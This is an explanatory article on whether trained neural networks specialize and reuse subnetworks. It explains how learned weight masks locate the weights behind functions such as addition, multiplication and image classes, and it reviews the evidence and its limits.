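# Specialization without reuse in subnetworks found by differentiable weight masks

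## Modules, reuse and the generalization problem

A neural network is functionally modular to the extent that different parts of it do different jobs (specialization) and the same part does the same job wherever that job comes up (reuse). A programmer can write one addition routine and call it from anywhere in the program. A neural network learns from examples, and ordinary training doesn't require it to learn a routine only once. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for the equivalent of such routines in ordinary trained networks. They found that different functions tended to occupy different weights. But when a task called for the same function in two places, the networks usually learned it twice, in separate sets of weights, instead of reusing it.

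### Weights, layers and subnetworks

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and outputs a number that depends on the total. Each connection multiplies the signal it carries by a number called its weight. Most networks arrange their units in layers, so that the output of one layer is the input of the next. During training, a program feeds the network examples, compares its output with the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training changes the weights but not which units are connected, so whatever the network has learned is stored in the weights, and finding where an ability is stored means finding the weights it depends on. A subnetwork is what remains of the network after some of the weights are set to zero.

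A feedforward network (FNN) passes its input once through successive layers, each with its own weights. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every time step and carries a memory from one step to the next. Learned gates control what enters and leaves the memory. A Transformer, the design behind current language models, takes in a whole sequence at once and applies the same weights at every position within a layer. Attention lets each position draw information from the others.

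Suppose a network receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, and must output a+b and c+d. The task requires only one skill, addition. An engineer would build one adder and send each pair through it, but training may produce two adders, one for a and b and another for c and d. You can't tell from the answers which solution the network learned, because both get the sums right.

How a network could use one adder for both pairs depends on its architecture. An FNN would have to process the pairs in two separate passes, because the adder's units can't hold two different sums at once. An LSTM could add the pairs at different time steps with the same weights. A Transformer could add both in a single layer, at different positions, provided that neither result depends on the other. Csordás and colleagues illustrate this limit with multiplication. One multiplier in one layer is enough for a×b + c×d. In a×b×c,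 the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, where a standard Transformer has different weights.

### What counts as a module

A functional module is a subnetwork identified by the function it performs. The module for a+b is the set of weights the network needs to compute a+b, however scattered they are. Most earlier studies instead looked for clusters of neurons with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the network, or for neurons with similar activity, which left it unclear whether a cluster had an identifiable function. More recently, according to *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), forcing a network's weights into clusters lowers its accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles.

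Csordás and colleagues first pick a target task, for example only the a+b half of the problem. They then freeze the trained network and learn a weight mask, a list of zeros and ones that keeps the weights the task requires and deletes the others.

The method masks weights rather than neurons because a neuron can do little more than pass signals along. In an LSTM, the current input and the stored memory drive the same gate through different weights. Someone who examined only the gate would find one shared part where the network carries out two separate calculations.

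Other researchers look for modules in a network's activity instead of its weights, and their results may differ from results about weights. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish three grades of modularity. In the strictest, distinct computations occupy distinct neurons. In the second, a rotation of the network's activity reveals independent subspaces (independent directions in the space of all activity patterns). In the loosest, a bounded linear map is enough to separate the computations. Across vision models, language models and recurrent networks, they found that many networks without the strictest kind were still clearly modular at the level of subspaces. A finding that a network is not modular is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which parts the researcher compared.

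When modules are defined by function, specialization is the degree to which a network uses different weights for different functions, such as addition and multiplication. Reuse is the degree to which it uses the same weights each time it needs the same function. Csordás and colleagues mostly avoid measuring these by counting shared weights, sensibly, because nobody knows how much sharing a good solution should have. They prefer to delete weights and test what the network can no longer do. Suppose the module for a+b is deleted from the four-number network. If the network still computes c+d correctly, it must have had a second adder. If c+d also fails, the two sums depended on some of the same weights, though these need not be the adder itself.

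The main argument for specialization is that it protects what a network has already learned. If addition and multiplication use separate weights, further training on multiplication cannot damage addition. Such damage, called catastrophic interference, is a persistent problem for networks that learn tasks one after another. Separate modules are also easier to interpret, because each can be given its own description. But specialization does not limit how many copies of the same function a network holds, so a specialized network can still be very wasteful.

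### Reuse is not composition

Composition means feeding the output of one function into another to solve a larger task. It is easily confused with reuse because well-written programs routinely do both. Csordás and colleagues distinguish the two in a footnote, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction.

Suppose the network must output (a+b)×(c+d). It could add a and b with one adder, add c and d with a second adder, and pass both sums to a multiplier. This network is compositional because the multiplier works on the results of the additions, as in the formula. But it doesn't reuse addition, since it has a separate adder for each sum.

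Now suppose the network must output only the two sums, and it computes a+b in one pass and c+d in the next with the same adder. It fully reuses the adder but doesn't compose functions, because no function receives another's output.

Researchers therefore cannot conclude from finding one adder that a network composes, or from finding two that it fails to, without separate evidence about composition.

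### Why a second copy costs something

A network with two adders gives correct answers on familiar problems, but one drawback is that its adders don't share training data. Each example of a+b trains only the first adder and each example of c+d only the second, while a single shared adder would learn from both.

The other part concerns the range of inputs a module trains on. Csordás and colleagues consider a network that must compute both a×b and (c+d)×e, with all inputs drawn from the same range. If every letter stands for a digit from 0 to 9, a multiplier used only for a×b trains on first factors from 0 to 9. In (c+d)×e, the first factor ranges from 0 to 18, and it is 10 or more for 45 of the 100 equally likely pairs of c and d. A multiplier shared by both expressions would train on all of these cases. If a were later 15 and b were 7, the shared multiplier would have trained on products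 of this size, whereas a separate copy for a×b would have to extrapolate.

The copy that serves (c+d)×e already covers the wider range, so it would gain only more examples from the merger. The second factor never exceeds 9 in either expression. The merger also requires the value of a to reach the shared multiplier in the same form as the sum c+d. Csordás and colleagues suspect that routing, which means carrying information unchanged to the weights that should process it, is hard for ordinary networks to learn.

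### From missing reuse to new combinations

The wider hope is that reuse will lead to systematic generalization, meaning correct behaviour on unseen combinations of known parts that follow the same rules as the training examples. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) give the example of a person who knows what "twice" means, learns the invented verb "to dax", and immediately understands "dax twice". They built a set of artificial commands, SCAN, to test for this ability, and found that recurrent networks did very well on some new commands and failed badly on others.

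The two outcomes differed in how the test data related to the training data. Test data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when they come from the same source as the training data, as when one shuffles all the examples and sets a fifth aside for testing. They are out-of-distribution when they differ systematically from the training data, for example by including longer commands or a verb that appeared in training only by itself. A network can have near-perfect accuracy on IID test data and very low accuracy on out-of-distribution data.

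The four-number network illustrates how reuse might matter for generalization. Its training data might contain sums of every sort in the first pair but only sums without a carry in the second, such as 21+13 and never 27+15. Every digit would still appear in every position of the second pair. A network with one adder would learn to carry from the first pair and could apply this to the second without further training, as long as the routing works. In a network with two adders, the second adder would never have had to carry, so there is no reason to expect it to get 27+15 right. Testing on second-pair sums with a carry would expose this problem, but an IID test would not include them.

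The worry that neural networks lack something like reusable modules is much older than weight masks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and that the design of neural networks, unlike that of systems that manipulate structured symbols, doesn't explain why the two abilities go together. One proposal they criticized had a basic feature for John as the lover and another, unrelated feature for John as the beloved, which is similar to the network with two adders.

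That argument concerned explanation more than performance. As Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, a mind that stored every sentence of a tiny language as a list would make no errors, but the list would not explain why no sentence was missing. Systematic generalization in the sense above concerns behaviour, so it can be tested directly, but whether networks achieve it is still disputed. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, claimed to have met the challenge with a network trained on a changing stream of compositional tasks. Goodale and Mascarenhas then gave the same network 100 randomly generated test strings from the grammar on which Lake and Baroni had compared it with people, and varied the words and colours in each. The network was right under every variation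 for only 51 strings, and wrong under every variation for 25. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, add that, ignoring the labels, 179 of the 200 validation tasks used combinations of grammar rules that had already occurred in training.

### The claim and two questions about it

In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021, Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber claimed that typical networks develop somewhat specialized subnetworks but do not reuse them. They also claimed that two tasks share weights mostly because they share input and output units, and hardly at all because they involve the same operation. On SCAN and a collection of school-style mathematics problems, they reported that some weights were used only for particular kinds of example, although the same rules applied to the others. They concluded that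 the networks had learned to recognize patterns instead of learning rules, and stated that systematic generalization requires reuse.

The field has not settled whether the claim about weights is true, or whether it holds beyond the fairly small networks studied. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) looks for such modules in a network that controls an underwater vehicle. It describes the evidence on functional modularity as mixed, partly because later work found that language and vision models often do break tasks into modular subnetworks. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, write that how learning organizes shared computation into specialized and reusable components "remains poorly understood".

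The second question is whether missing reuse explains why networks fail on new combinations, and answering yes to the first question does not settle it. If both adders in the four-number network have trained on every kind of sum, the duplication does not hurt its answers, even on new pairs of sums. A network with a single adder can still get 27+15 wrong if the numbers from the second pair reach the adder in a form it has never processed.

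## How a learned mask picks out a subnetwork

Both questions depend on which weights a network uses for which function, and you can't tell this by looking at the weights. A single layer that connects 2,000 units to another 2,000 has four million of them. Csordás and colleagues first train the network until it makes almost no mistakes on the whole problem. They then search for the weights each function uses with a second round of training, which changes only the mask.

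### From keep-probabilities to a mask

Csordás and colleagues always used part of the network's training data as the target task, such as the addition examples alone, so the mask only has to locate an ability the network already has.

Each weight has its own adjustable number, called a logit and written l. The sigmoid function, σ(l) = 1/(1 + e^(−l)), converts the logit into the probability of keeping the weight. Every weight starts with a probability of 0.9 of being kept, which corresponds to a logit of ln 9, or about 2.197. The search therefore begins with a nearly complete network and removes weights from it.

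At each step, the program decides at random which weights to keep, using these probabilities. An ordinary coin toss would produce the decision, but training also needs to know how the error would have changed if the logit had been slightly higher. A toss gives no answer to that, because its result jumps between 0 and 1. The Gumbel-sigmoid solves the problem by separating the randomness from the logit. The program draws two random numbers, U₁ and U₂, evenly spread between 0 and 1, and computes

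s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

where τ, the temperature, controls how close s tends to come to 0 or 1. Once the draws are fixed, s changes smoothly with l. The program keeps the weight if s is above 0.5.

Suppose a weight still has its starting logit of 2.197, and τ is 1. If the draws are U₁ = 0.5 and U₂ = 0.2, then log U₁ / log U₂ is 0.431, the logarithm of that is −0.842, and s is σ(3.040), about 0.95, so the mask keeps the weight. If the draws are U₁ = 0.02 and U₂ = 0.9, the ratio is 37.1, its logarithm is 3.614, and s is σ(−1.417), about 0.20, so the mask removes the weight.

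The condition s > 0.5 holds exactly when U₁ is greater than U₂ raised to the power e^l, and e^l is 9 for the starting logit. In the first draw, 0.2⁹ is about 0.0000005, which is below 0.5, so the weight survives. In the second, 0.9⁹ is 0.39, which is above 0.02, so it does not. Averaged over all draws, U₂⁹ is 1/10, so U₁ falls below it one time in ten and the weight survives with probability 0.9, as intended. Csordás and colleagues prove that the survival probability matches the intended one for every logit. The temperature cancels out of the condition, so it has no effect on which weights survive a given draw, and they set it to 1 throughout.

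The mask has to consist of zeros and ones, so the value of s can't serve as the mask itself. Multiplying a weight by 0.95, for example, would shrink it instead of keeping it. With values between zero and one, mask training could rescale every weight separately, and networks learn new functions by adjusting the size of their weights. The mask might then pick out a function that mask training had just created.

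So the program rounds s to 0 or 1, but in a way that still lets training proceed:

b = [1(s > 0.5) − s]_stop + s

The term 1(s > 0.5) is 1 if the weight survives and 0 if it doesn't. The subscript "stop" means that training treats everything in the brackets as a constant. In the first draw b is (1 − 0.95) + 0.95 = 1, and in the second it is (0 − 0.20) + 0.20 = 0. The gradient for the logit, however, is computed only through the last s, as if no rounding had happened. This trick, the straight-through estimator, deliberately uses a slightly wrong gradient. Csordás and colleagues point out that the errors can't accumulate, because there is only one rounding step on any path from the loss back to a logit.

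The network then runs with each weight w replaced by w × b. If deleting a weight increases the error, training raises its logit. This works even on a step where the draw deleted the weight, because the gradient still depends on whether restoring it would have reduced the error.

So far nothing encourages deletion. For that, the program adds a penalty to the error,

r = α × (l₁ + l₂ + … + l_N)

which pushes every logit down with the same force, α, whatever its current value. A weight that the target task needs gets an opposing push from the error. A weight that the task doesn't need gets none, and its logit keeps falling. In the arithmetic experiments, the optimizer (Adam, which rescales each update to a roughly standard size) moves such a logit by about 0.01 per step, so it would drop from 2.197 to below zero in some 220 of the 20,000 steps of mask training.

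The final mask is deterministic and keeps each weight whose keep-probability is above 0.5, which is the same as a logit above zero. Csordás and colleagues found that most probabilities were close to 0 or 1 by the end of training, so few were near the cut-off.

### How strong the penalty should be

The result depends heavily on α. If α is too small, the mask keeps weights that the task doesn't need, and two functions seem to share more weights than they do. If α is too large, the mask removes weights that the function depends on.

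Csordás and colleagues set α using a mask trained on the full task, which should leave the network's accuracy almost unchanged. They raise α until accuracy starts to fall, then lower it slightly until the masked network has, for example, more than 95% of its original accuracy. In the addition and multiplication network, the amount of sharing was not very sensitive to the exact value, and the same value suited networks with layers of 800 and of 2,000 units. The value doesn't carry over between problems, however. They masked a Transformer with batches of 256 examples both for the SCAN commands and for collecting the terms of a polynomial, but the penalty for SCAN was 1,000 times as strong.

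I find it reassuring that this procedure sets α by how well a mask for the whole task works, without regard to whether the masks for the parts are separate, which is the question under investigation.

 

Networks too small for their task tend to share more weights, so two functions can appear to belong together only because the network is small. Even when a network could already solve the arithmetic task, enlarging it changed the proportion of shared weights.

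### Counting shared weights, and why accuracy is better

Csordás and colleagues measure the overlap between the masks for two functions with two ratios. Intersection over Union (IoU) divides the number of shared weights by the number that appear in at least one mask. Intersection over Minimum (IoMin) divides the number of shared weights by the number in the smaller mask.

Suppose the mask for addition keeps 1,000 weights, the mask for multiplication keeps 3,800, and 500 weights are in both. Together the masks cover 4,300 weights, so IoU is 500/4,300, or 0.12. IoMin divides by the size of the smaller mask, so it is 500/1,000, or 0.50. The low IoU comes partly from the difference in size. Even if the multiplication mask kept all 1,000 addition weights, IoU would only be 1,000/3,800, or 0.26, while IoMin would be 1. The sizes are based on the real network, where the multiplication mask kept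 about 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask.

Neither ratio has an obvious baseline. If the two masks were unrelated, they would share about 380 weights by chance in a layer of 10,000 weights and about four in a layer of a million. Since the right amount of sharing is also unknown, Csordás and colleagues recommend drawing conclusions from overlap only when it is very far from a clear reference value, as when they expected 100% sharing and measured less than 20%.

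Otherwise the researchers rely on accuracy. They train a mask on task A and test the remaining subnetwork on both A and B. If it solves A but fails on B, its weights are enough for A but not for B. Then they invert the mask, which deletes the subnetwork for A and keeps everything else. If the rest of the network fails on A but still solves B, the deleted weights were necessary for A but not for B.

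Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the inverted mask gives a clear answer only when the two tasks use entirely separate weights. If both tasks use the same output weights, inverting the mask for A deletes those weights too, and B fails even if the tasks shared no weights before the output layer. One way around this is to invert the mask only in the hidden layers and keep all the connections that the full task needs in the input and output layers.

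### Other ways to learn a mask

Later studies also masked frozen weights but learned the mask differently. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images or sentences, then looked for subnetworks that handled one part of the rule, such as whether one shape is inside another. They replaced the random draws with continuous sparsification, which Savarese and colleagues had developed to shrink networks. Each weight has an adjustable number s and is multiplied by σ(β × s), where β rises to 200 during training. A weight with s = 0.05 has a multiplier of 0.51 when β is 1 and 0.99995 when β is 200. With s = −0.05, the multiplier goes from 0.49 to 0.00005.

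This method uses no randomness, and Savarese and colleagues reported that it found smaller and more accurate subnetworks than random masks did. The drawback is that the mask rescales the weights for much of the search and becomes binary only at the end. Csordás and colleagues wanted to rule out such rescaling. The penalty also differs, because it sums the multipliers and so approximates the number of weights that remain. It stops affecting a weight's multiplier once that multiplier has settled near 0 or 1.

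A more serious difference is how Lepori and colleagues chose their settings. For each network and each part of the rule, they tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting value and first layer to mask. Among the combinations whose subnetwork reached 90% accuracy on its own task, they kept the one where deleting the subnetwork hurt that task most relative to the other. This selects the settings that make the network look most modular. It is a reasonable way to find out whether a modular division exists at all, but a poor way to estimate how modular the typical network is. Subnetwork size also varied widely. In two image networks of the same design, both with 100% accuracy, the subnetwork for "inside" had about 2.4 million weights in one and fewer than 200,000 in the other. Some of that difference may be real, but the search had also picked a different first layer to mask in each.

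Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, fixed the size of the subnetwork in advance. Each weight had a score, training adjusted the scores, and the network ran with only the top-scoring q% of the weights. The network had two halves, each of which received an image of one handwritten digit, and they measured what share of the selected weights lay in each half. They set q to 5%, the largest value at which the mask for a digit still lay entirely in the half that received it, in the version of the network with the fewest connections between its halves.

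Fixing the mask's size avoids comparing small masks with large ones, but then the mask can't be used to measure how many weights a function needs. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that their measure depends on choices such as the learning rate and the length of mask training. They checked it against two measures that don't use masks, one based on retraining a small output stage and the other on correlations in activity. All three rose as the connections between the network's halves became sparser.

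Researchers have also used masks to test whether a language model computes a particular piece of information. The older approach, probing, trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity, but a powerful classifier may learn to compute the information itself. Subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021, instead learns a random mask over the model's frozen weights. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) masks whole neurons within one Transformer block. It trains the mask to group the block's outputs by a hypothesized variable, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, rather than to produce correct answers. To check the result, it classifies new outputs by comparing them with one stored example from each group, so the classifier has very little to learn.

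### Does the mask find a function or create one?

The large feedforward network in the addition and multiplication experiment has more than 12 million weights, and a mask can keep or delete each one independently, so one of the many possible subnetworks might solve the target task by accident. Zhou and colleagues showed in 2019 that this can happen. They learned masks for networks whose random weights were never trained, and the masked networks performed well above chance. Ramanujan and colleagues found the same a year later. So finding a subnetwork that solves addition isn't enough to prove that the trained network was using those weights for addition.

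Csordás and colleagues give reasons to expect less of this in their experiments. Training has already tuned the weights to the task, so the easiest way for a mask to score well is to select the weights that already do the job. Also, the masks of Zhou and colleagues did best on recognizing handwritten digits and worse on harder tasks, and some of the tasks here are much harder. These arguments are plausible, but they don't include any measurements.

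To test whether a trained mask had created a new method, they applied it to only about half of the network, either the layers near the input or those near the output, and left the rest complete. If the method were new, the masked half would produce signals that the other half couldn't use, and accuracy would collapse. Across a Transformer on SCAN, an image network and several arithmetic networks, accuracy mostly fell only slightly. The exception was a large feedforward network on the double-addition task, with four layers of 2,000 units. When they masked its layers near the input, accuracy stayed well above chance but fell much more than elsewhere.

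Csordás and colleagues suspect that this network had far more weights than it needed and combined several pathways to produce its answer. If so, the mask would remove some pathways from the early layers while the complete later layers still relied on all of them. A smaller version, with 800 units per layer, behaved like the other networks, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The exception complicates the case against reuse, which rests mainly on the double addition task.

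A more direct control is to train masks on networks that have never learned the task. Béna and Goodman found that masks performed substantially better on trained networks than on these. Lepori and colleagues could still find subnetworks in untrained networks that solved one part of the odd-one-out rule and not the other, so finding such a subnetwork proves little. Deleting the subnetwork had different effects in trained and untrained networks. In untrained image networks, it reduced accuracy to chance on everything. In untrained language models, it often damaged the wrong part of the rule. Most of the trained networks showed the expected damage, though three patterns of results were not significantly different from those of random networks.

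Deleting the subnetwork is the better test because the mask is trained only to solve the target task with few weights, not to leave the rest of the network able to do the other task. This advantage is weaker in the work of Lepori and colleagues, because their search over settings did select for that outcome. They also gave the random networks the settings that had worked best for the trained ones, without a new search, which favours the trained networks somewhat.

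Circuit probing offers some further support. Lepori and colleagues trained a small arithmetic model on two tasks. A nonlinear classifier could recover a variable that the model didn't need to compute for the task at hand, but the mask couldn't.

Failure after a deletion, however, shows only that the network needed the deleted weights, not that they compute the function in question. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons in a small language model that had a large effect on its answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero changed almost nothing. But the effect disappeared when the 12 neurons were instead given their values from other capital questions. Their activity was nearly the same whatever the question, so zeroing them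 removed a constant that later layers relied on, with no sign that it removed information about a particular city. Deleting weights can presumably do the same kind of damage.

### One subnetwork or several

Even if a mask finds weights that the network uses, other weights might have served as well. Csordás and colleagues tested whether their method finds the same weights each time. They trained ten image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, chose ten random pairs of classes for each network, and trained two masks for every pair. The two masks had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 93.26%.

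That is high, but it covers only one type of network and one type of task. It also measures whether the search is repeatable, not whether its result is unique. Both masks start from the same nearly complete network, so they may well select the same subnetwork even if other solutions exist. Csordás and colleagues note that masks would find different subsets if a network contained several redundant ones.

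Redundancy caused trouble on SCAN. With large word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each word), many different sets of input weights could do the same job, and the final mask deleted the entire layer. For example, suppose any one of ten interchangeable weights is enough, and each is kept with probability 0.4. At least one survives in 99.4% of random draws, so the network almost always works during mask training, but the final cut-off at 0.5 deletes all ten. Shrinking the embeddings to 16 numbers per word avoided the problem. Redundancy also occurs in the double-addition networks, where it bears directly on the question of reuse.

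Recent work suggests that a unique subnetwork is the exception, at least for small problems. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could test every possible subnetwork. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found many subnetworks that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and several consistent accounts of what each one was computing. XOR has only four possible inputs, so perfect agreement is easy to achieve, and a harder task would rule out more candidates. But the standard criteria don't guarantee that only one would remain.

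For pretrained language models, the best evidence concerns neurons instead of weights. Yavuz used two-step riddles, such as one with the intermediate answer Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, and the final answer Scar. For each riddle he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with what it had been when the model answered only the first step. In most cases the model then preferred the intermediate answer. He tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, looking for pairs of subsets that shared no neurons and could each change the answer on their own. He found such pairs in 3 of 10 riddles for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

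They were more common when the model was unsure, appearing in 13 of 15 riddles with a small margin between the two answers and in 4 of 13 with a large one. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large margins after seeing some of the results, so this pattern is tentative. Showing that a set of neurons can change an answer is also a weaker claim than showing that a subnetwork performs a function, and an uncertain model's answer is easy to change. He cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found structurally different whole subnetworks for the same task in large language models, all of them faithful to the model's behaviour.

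According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different subnetwork, which it describes as a core limitation of the field. It cites a 2025 result in which paraphrasing the prompts was enough to change the subnetwork. The stability check on CIFAR-10 doesn't address this, because it only compared masks for the same pair of classes.

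Low overlap between two masks is hard to interpret if several subnetworks can compute the same function. A network might have two adders that both serve a+b and c+d, and the search might happen to pick one for the first sum and the other for the second. Inverted masks are less prone to this problem because they test directly whether the network can still compute c+d without the weights for a+b. But passing that test doesn't show that the intact network computes c+d without those weights. Other researchers have found components in language models that take over when the usual ones are deleted, so the intact network may have used the same adder for both sums.

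## Specialization: different functions in different weights

Csordás and colleagues tested for specialization with a task that makes it easy for a network to mix two functions together. The network receives two numbers between 0 and 99 and a flag that specifies addition or multiplication, and it must output the last two digits of the result. For 34 and 27, the correct output is 61 for addition and 18 for multiplication, since 34 × 27 = 918.

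### Addition and multiplication in one network

Both operations use the same input and output units. Each of the four digits has ten input units, exactly one of which is on, and the flag has two more, for a total of 42. The answer has ten output units for each of its two digits. Sharing these units biases the network towards sharing weights, so if separate weights for adding and multiplying emerge anyway, training must have separated them.

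Csordás and colleagues trained an FNN with five layers of 2,000 units and an LSTM with 256 units. The LSTM received the same input at three time steps and answered at the last one. Once both networks got almost every problem right, the researchers froze the weights and trained one mask on the addition examples and another on the multiplication examples.

The multiplication mask kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, which makes sense because multiplication combines more terms. For example, the tens digit of 34 + 27 depends on 3 + 2 and the carry from 4 + 7, while the tens digit of 34 × 27 depends on 3 × 7, 4 × 2 and the carry from 4 × 7. In both networks, the two masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers between them. Csordás and colleagues suggest that some of the extra sharing comes from weights that read the flag and select the operation.

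Because the difference in size keeps the overlap low whatever the network has learned, the accuracy figures are more informative. Csordás and colleagues obtained these averages, in percent, over ten runs:

| Network | Test problems | Whole network | Only addition weights | Addition weights deleted | Only multiplication weights | Multiplication weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNN | Addition | 100 | 100 | 13 | 1 | 20 |
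| FNN | Multiplication | 100 | 0 | 69 | 100 | 17 |
| LSTM | Addition | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 100 | 3 | 6 | 100 | 2 |

Each mask keeps enough weights to perform its own operation but fails at the other. This is weaker evidence of specialization than it seems, because the addition mask is never trained on examples with the multiplication flag. Its training therefore gives no incentive to keep the weights that detect that flag, and the masked network could fail at multiplication only because it no longer detects the flag.

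With only the addition weights, the FNN largely ignored the flag and added. It got 0% of the multiplication problems right. A perfect adder would get 0.4%, because a + b and a × b end in the same two digits for 40 of the 10,000 possible pairs (2 and 2, for example). The LSTM, given the wrong flag, mostly produced a number that was neither the sum nor the product. Csordás and colleagues take this as a sign that the LSTM's two operations are more intertwined than the FNN's.

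The networks do poorly with inverted masks, so the separation is only partial. After losing its addition weights, the FNN scored 69% on multiplication and 13% on addition, which is the only result that resembles specialization. Deleting its multiplication weights ruined its performance on both operations. The LSTM failed at both operations after either deletion. Its 6% on multiplication is about what a network would score by always answering 00, which is right for 5.2% of the pairs.

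Csordás and colleagues expected this, because the two operations share many input and output weights, which an inverted mask also deletes. Inverting the mask only in the hidden layers would show how much of the failure comes from the shared weights, but they report that version only for the double-addition task, which tests reuse. They conclude that the networks have some bias towards specialization, but doubt it's strong enough to prevent catastrophic interference.

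### Weights that only one image class needs

Csordás and colleagues also looked for specialization in convolutional networks (CNNs), which classify images by sliding small filters across them, applying the same weights at every position. Researchers generally expect image classes to share most of these filters, since a filter that detects edges helps identify both ships and trucks.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10, then trained a control mask on all ten classes and ten more masks that each left out one class. If a weight is useful only for recognizing airplanes, the mask trained without airplanes should delete it. They always used the control mask in the output layer, since otherwise a network could have failed on a class just because the mask had disconnected that class's output unit.

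In a simple CNN with four convolutional layers, accuracy on the left-out class fell by 40 to 60%, while the other classes lost little. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network with 93% accuracy on the full problem, the drop was close to 100%. The simple CNN was trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Without dropout, it also lost accuracy on the left-out class, but 30 to 40% less.

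The errors suggest what the deleted weights did. Without the weights for airplanes, the simple CNN misclassified airplanes as birds or ships, which often have the same blue background. Removing the weights for cats improved its accuracy on dogs, and vice versa. The other networks confused mostly the same classes, so Csordás and colleagues attribute the pattern to the images rather than the architecture.

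Whether these weights count as a module is less clear than in the arithmetic case. The addition mask kept a subnetwork that could add, but this mask removes the weights the network needs to recognize airplanes, and the researchers didn't test whether those weights could do so on their own. They may be far from enough. For instance, they could tip the decision towards "airplane" after other weights have detected features that several classes share, which would fit the confusion with birds and ships.

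Mask training may also exaggerate how exclusive the weights are. When a mask is trained without airplanes, the network still has an output unit for airplanes, and any activity in that unit on a picture of a bird counts as error. Training therefore reduces the error by deleting weights that feed the unit, including weights that other classes use a little. In the arithmetic experiments, the constant penalty was mostly the only pressure to remove a weight that the target task didn't need. So the near-total loss in ResNet-110 is good evidence that a mask can switch off one class with little harm to the rest, but weaker evidence that the network kept separate weights for each class.

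### Subroutines inside a single task

A network might use separate subnetworks for different tasks, such as adding and multiplying or recognizing airplanes and recognizing birds, but still handle each task as a whole. Lepori and colleagues asked whether networks also separate the steps of a single task. They use the term structural compositionality to mean that a network breaks a task into subroutines, performs these in separate subnetworks and combines the results.

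The tasks all have the same form. In the Inside-Contact task, every image contains two shapes and follows the rule if one shape is inside the other and the two are touching. The network is given four images, three of which follow the rule, and must pick the fourth. It could check for "inside" and "contact" separately and combine the answers, or it could learn a single template for images with both properties without computing either one by itself. Another image task combines "inside" with the number of shapes, and a third combines "contact" with the number of shapes.

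The mask for the "inside" subnetwork was trained on a version of the task in which only "inside" mattered, whether or not the shapes touched. The subnetwork was then tested on images closer to the full network's training data, where the three matching images always had both properties. In one test set the odd image lacked only "inside", and in the other it lacked only "contact". A subnetwork for "inside" should do well on the first set and badly on the second. When it is deleted, the rest of the network should do better on the second set than on the first. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy on both.

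In one language task, three sentences have a singular subject and a singular verb, and the odd one out breaks the agreement, as in "the senator to the side of the parents are young". The two subroutines check whether the subject is singular and whether the verb is singular. A second task does the same for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and the nouns they refer to. Each language task also has a plural version.

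Lepori and colleagues trained three copies of each network on each task. The image networks were ResNet50 and a wider variant of it, and the language network was BERT-Small, a Transformer with four layers. They also tried a Transformer for images but left it out because it never reached 90% accuracy on any task.

The study covered 16 combinations of network, task and subroutine, counting singular and plural sentences together. In all 16, the subnetwork did significantly better on its own subroutine than on the other. Deleting the subnetwork produced a significant difference in performance between the two subroutines in only 8. Each image result rests on three networks at most and each language result on six, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the network lacks modules. Still, the deletion test deserves more weight, because masks on untrained networks also passed the first test.

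The controls with untrained networks matter most for the image tasks. Lepori and colleagues compared the effects of deletion in trained and untrained networks for ten combinations, and seven differed significantly. The other three were all from ResNet50, for both subroutines of the Inside-Contact task and the "number" subroutine of the Number-Contact task. The researchers use Inside-Contact to explain structural compositionality, so it's awkward that their standard image network gave no clear evidence for it on that task. One reason may be a lack of data, because one of the three ResNet50s reached only 76% accuracy on the task, which left only two.

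For Number-Contact in ResNet50, deleting the "contact" subnetwork damaged mainly "contact", but deleting the "number" subnetwork had no such selective effect. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the network handles "contact" in a small, modular subnetwork and "number" more diffusely. Their own counts don't support the word "small". The "contact" subnetworks had about 8 million, 1 million and 6 million weights in the three networks, while those for "number" had between 0.2 and 1.8 million. The sizes aren't fully comparable, because the search over settings often began masking at different layers for the two subroutines. Even so, deleting different numbers of weights makes the selective effect harder to interpret.

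The researchers also pruned the three Number-Contact networks before the analysis, removing weights that weren't needed for the whole task. The results were nearly the same, so spare weights don't seem to explain the mixed pattern.

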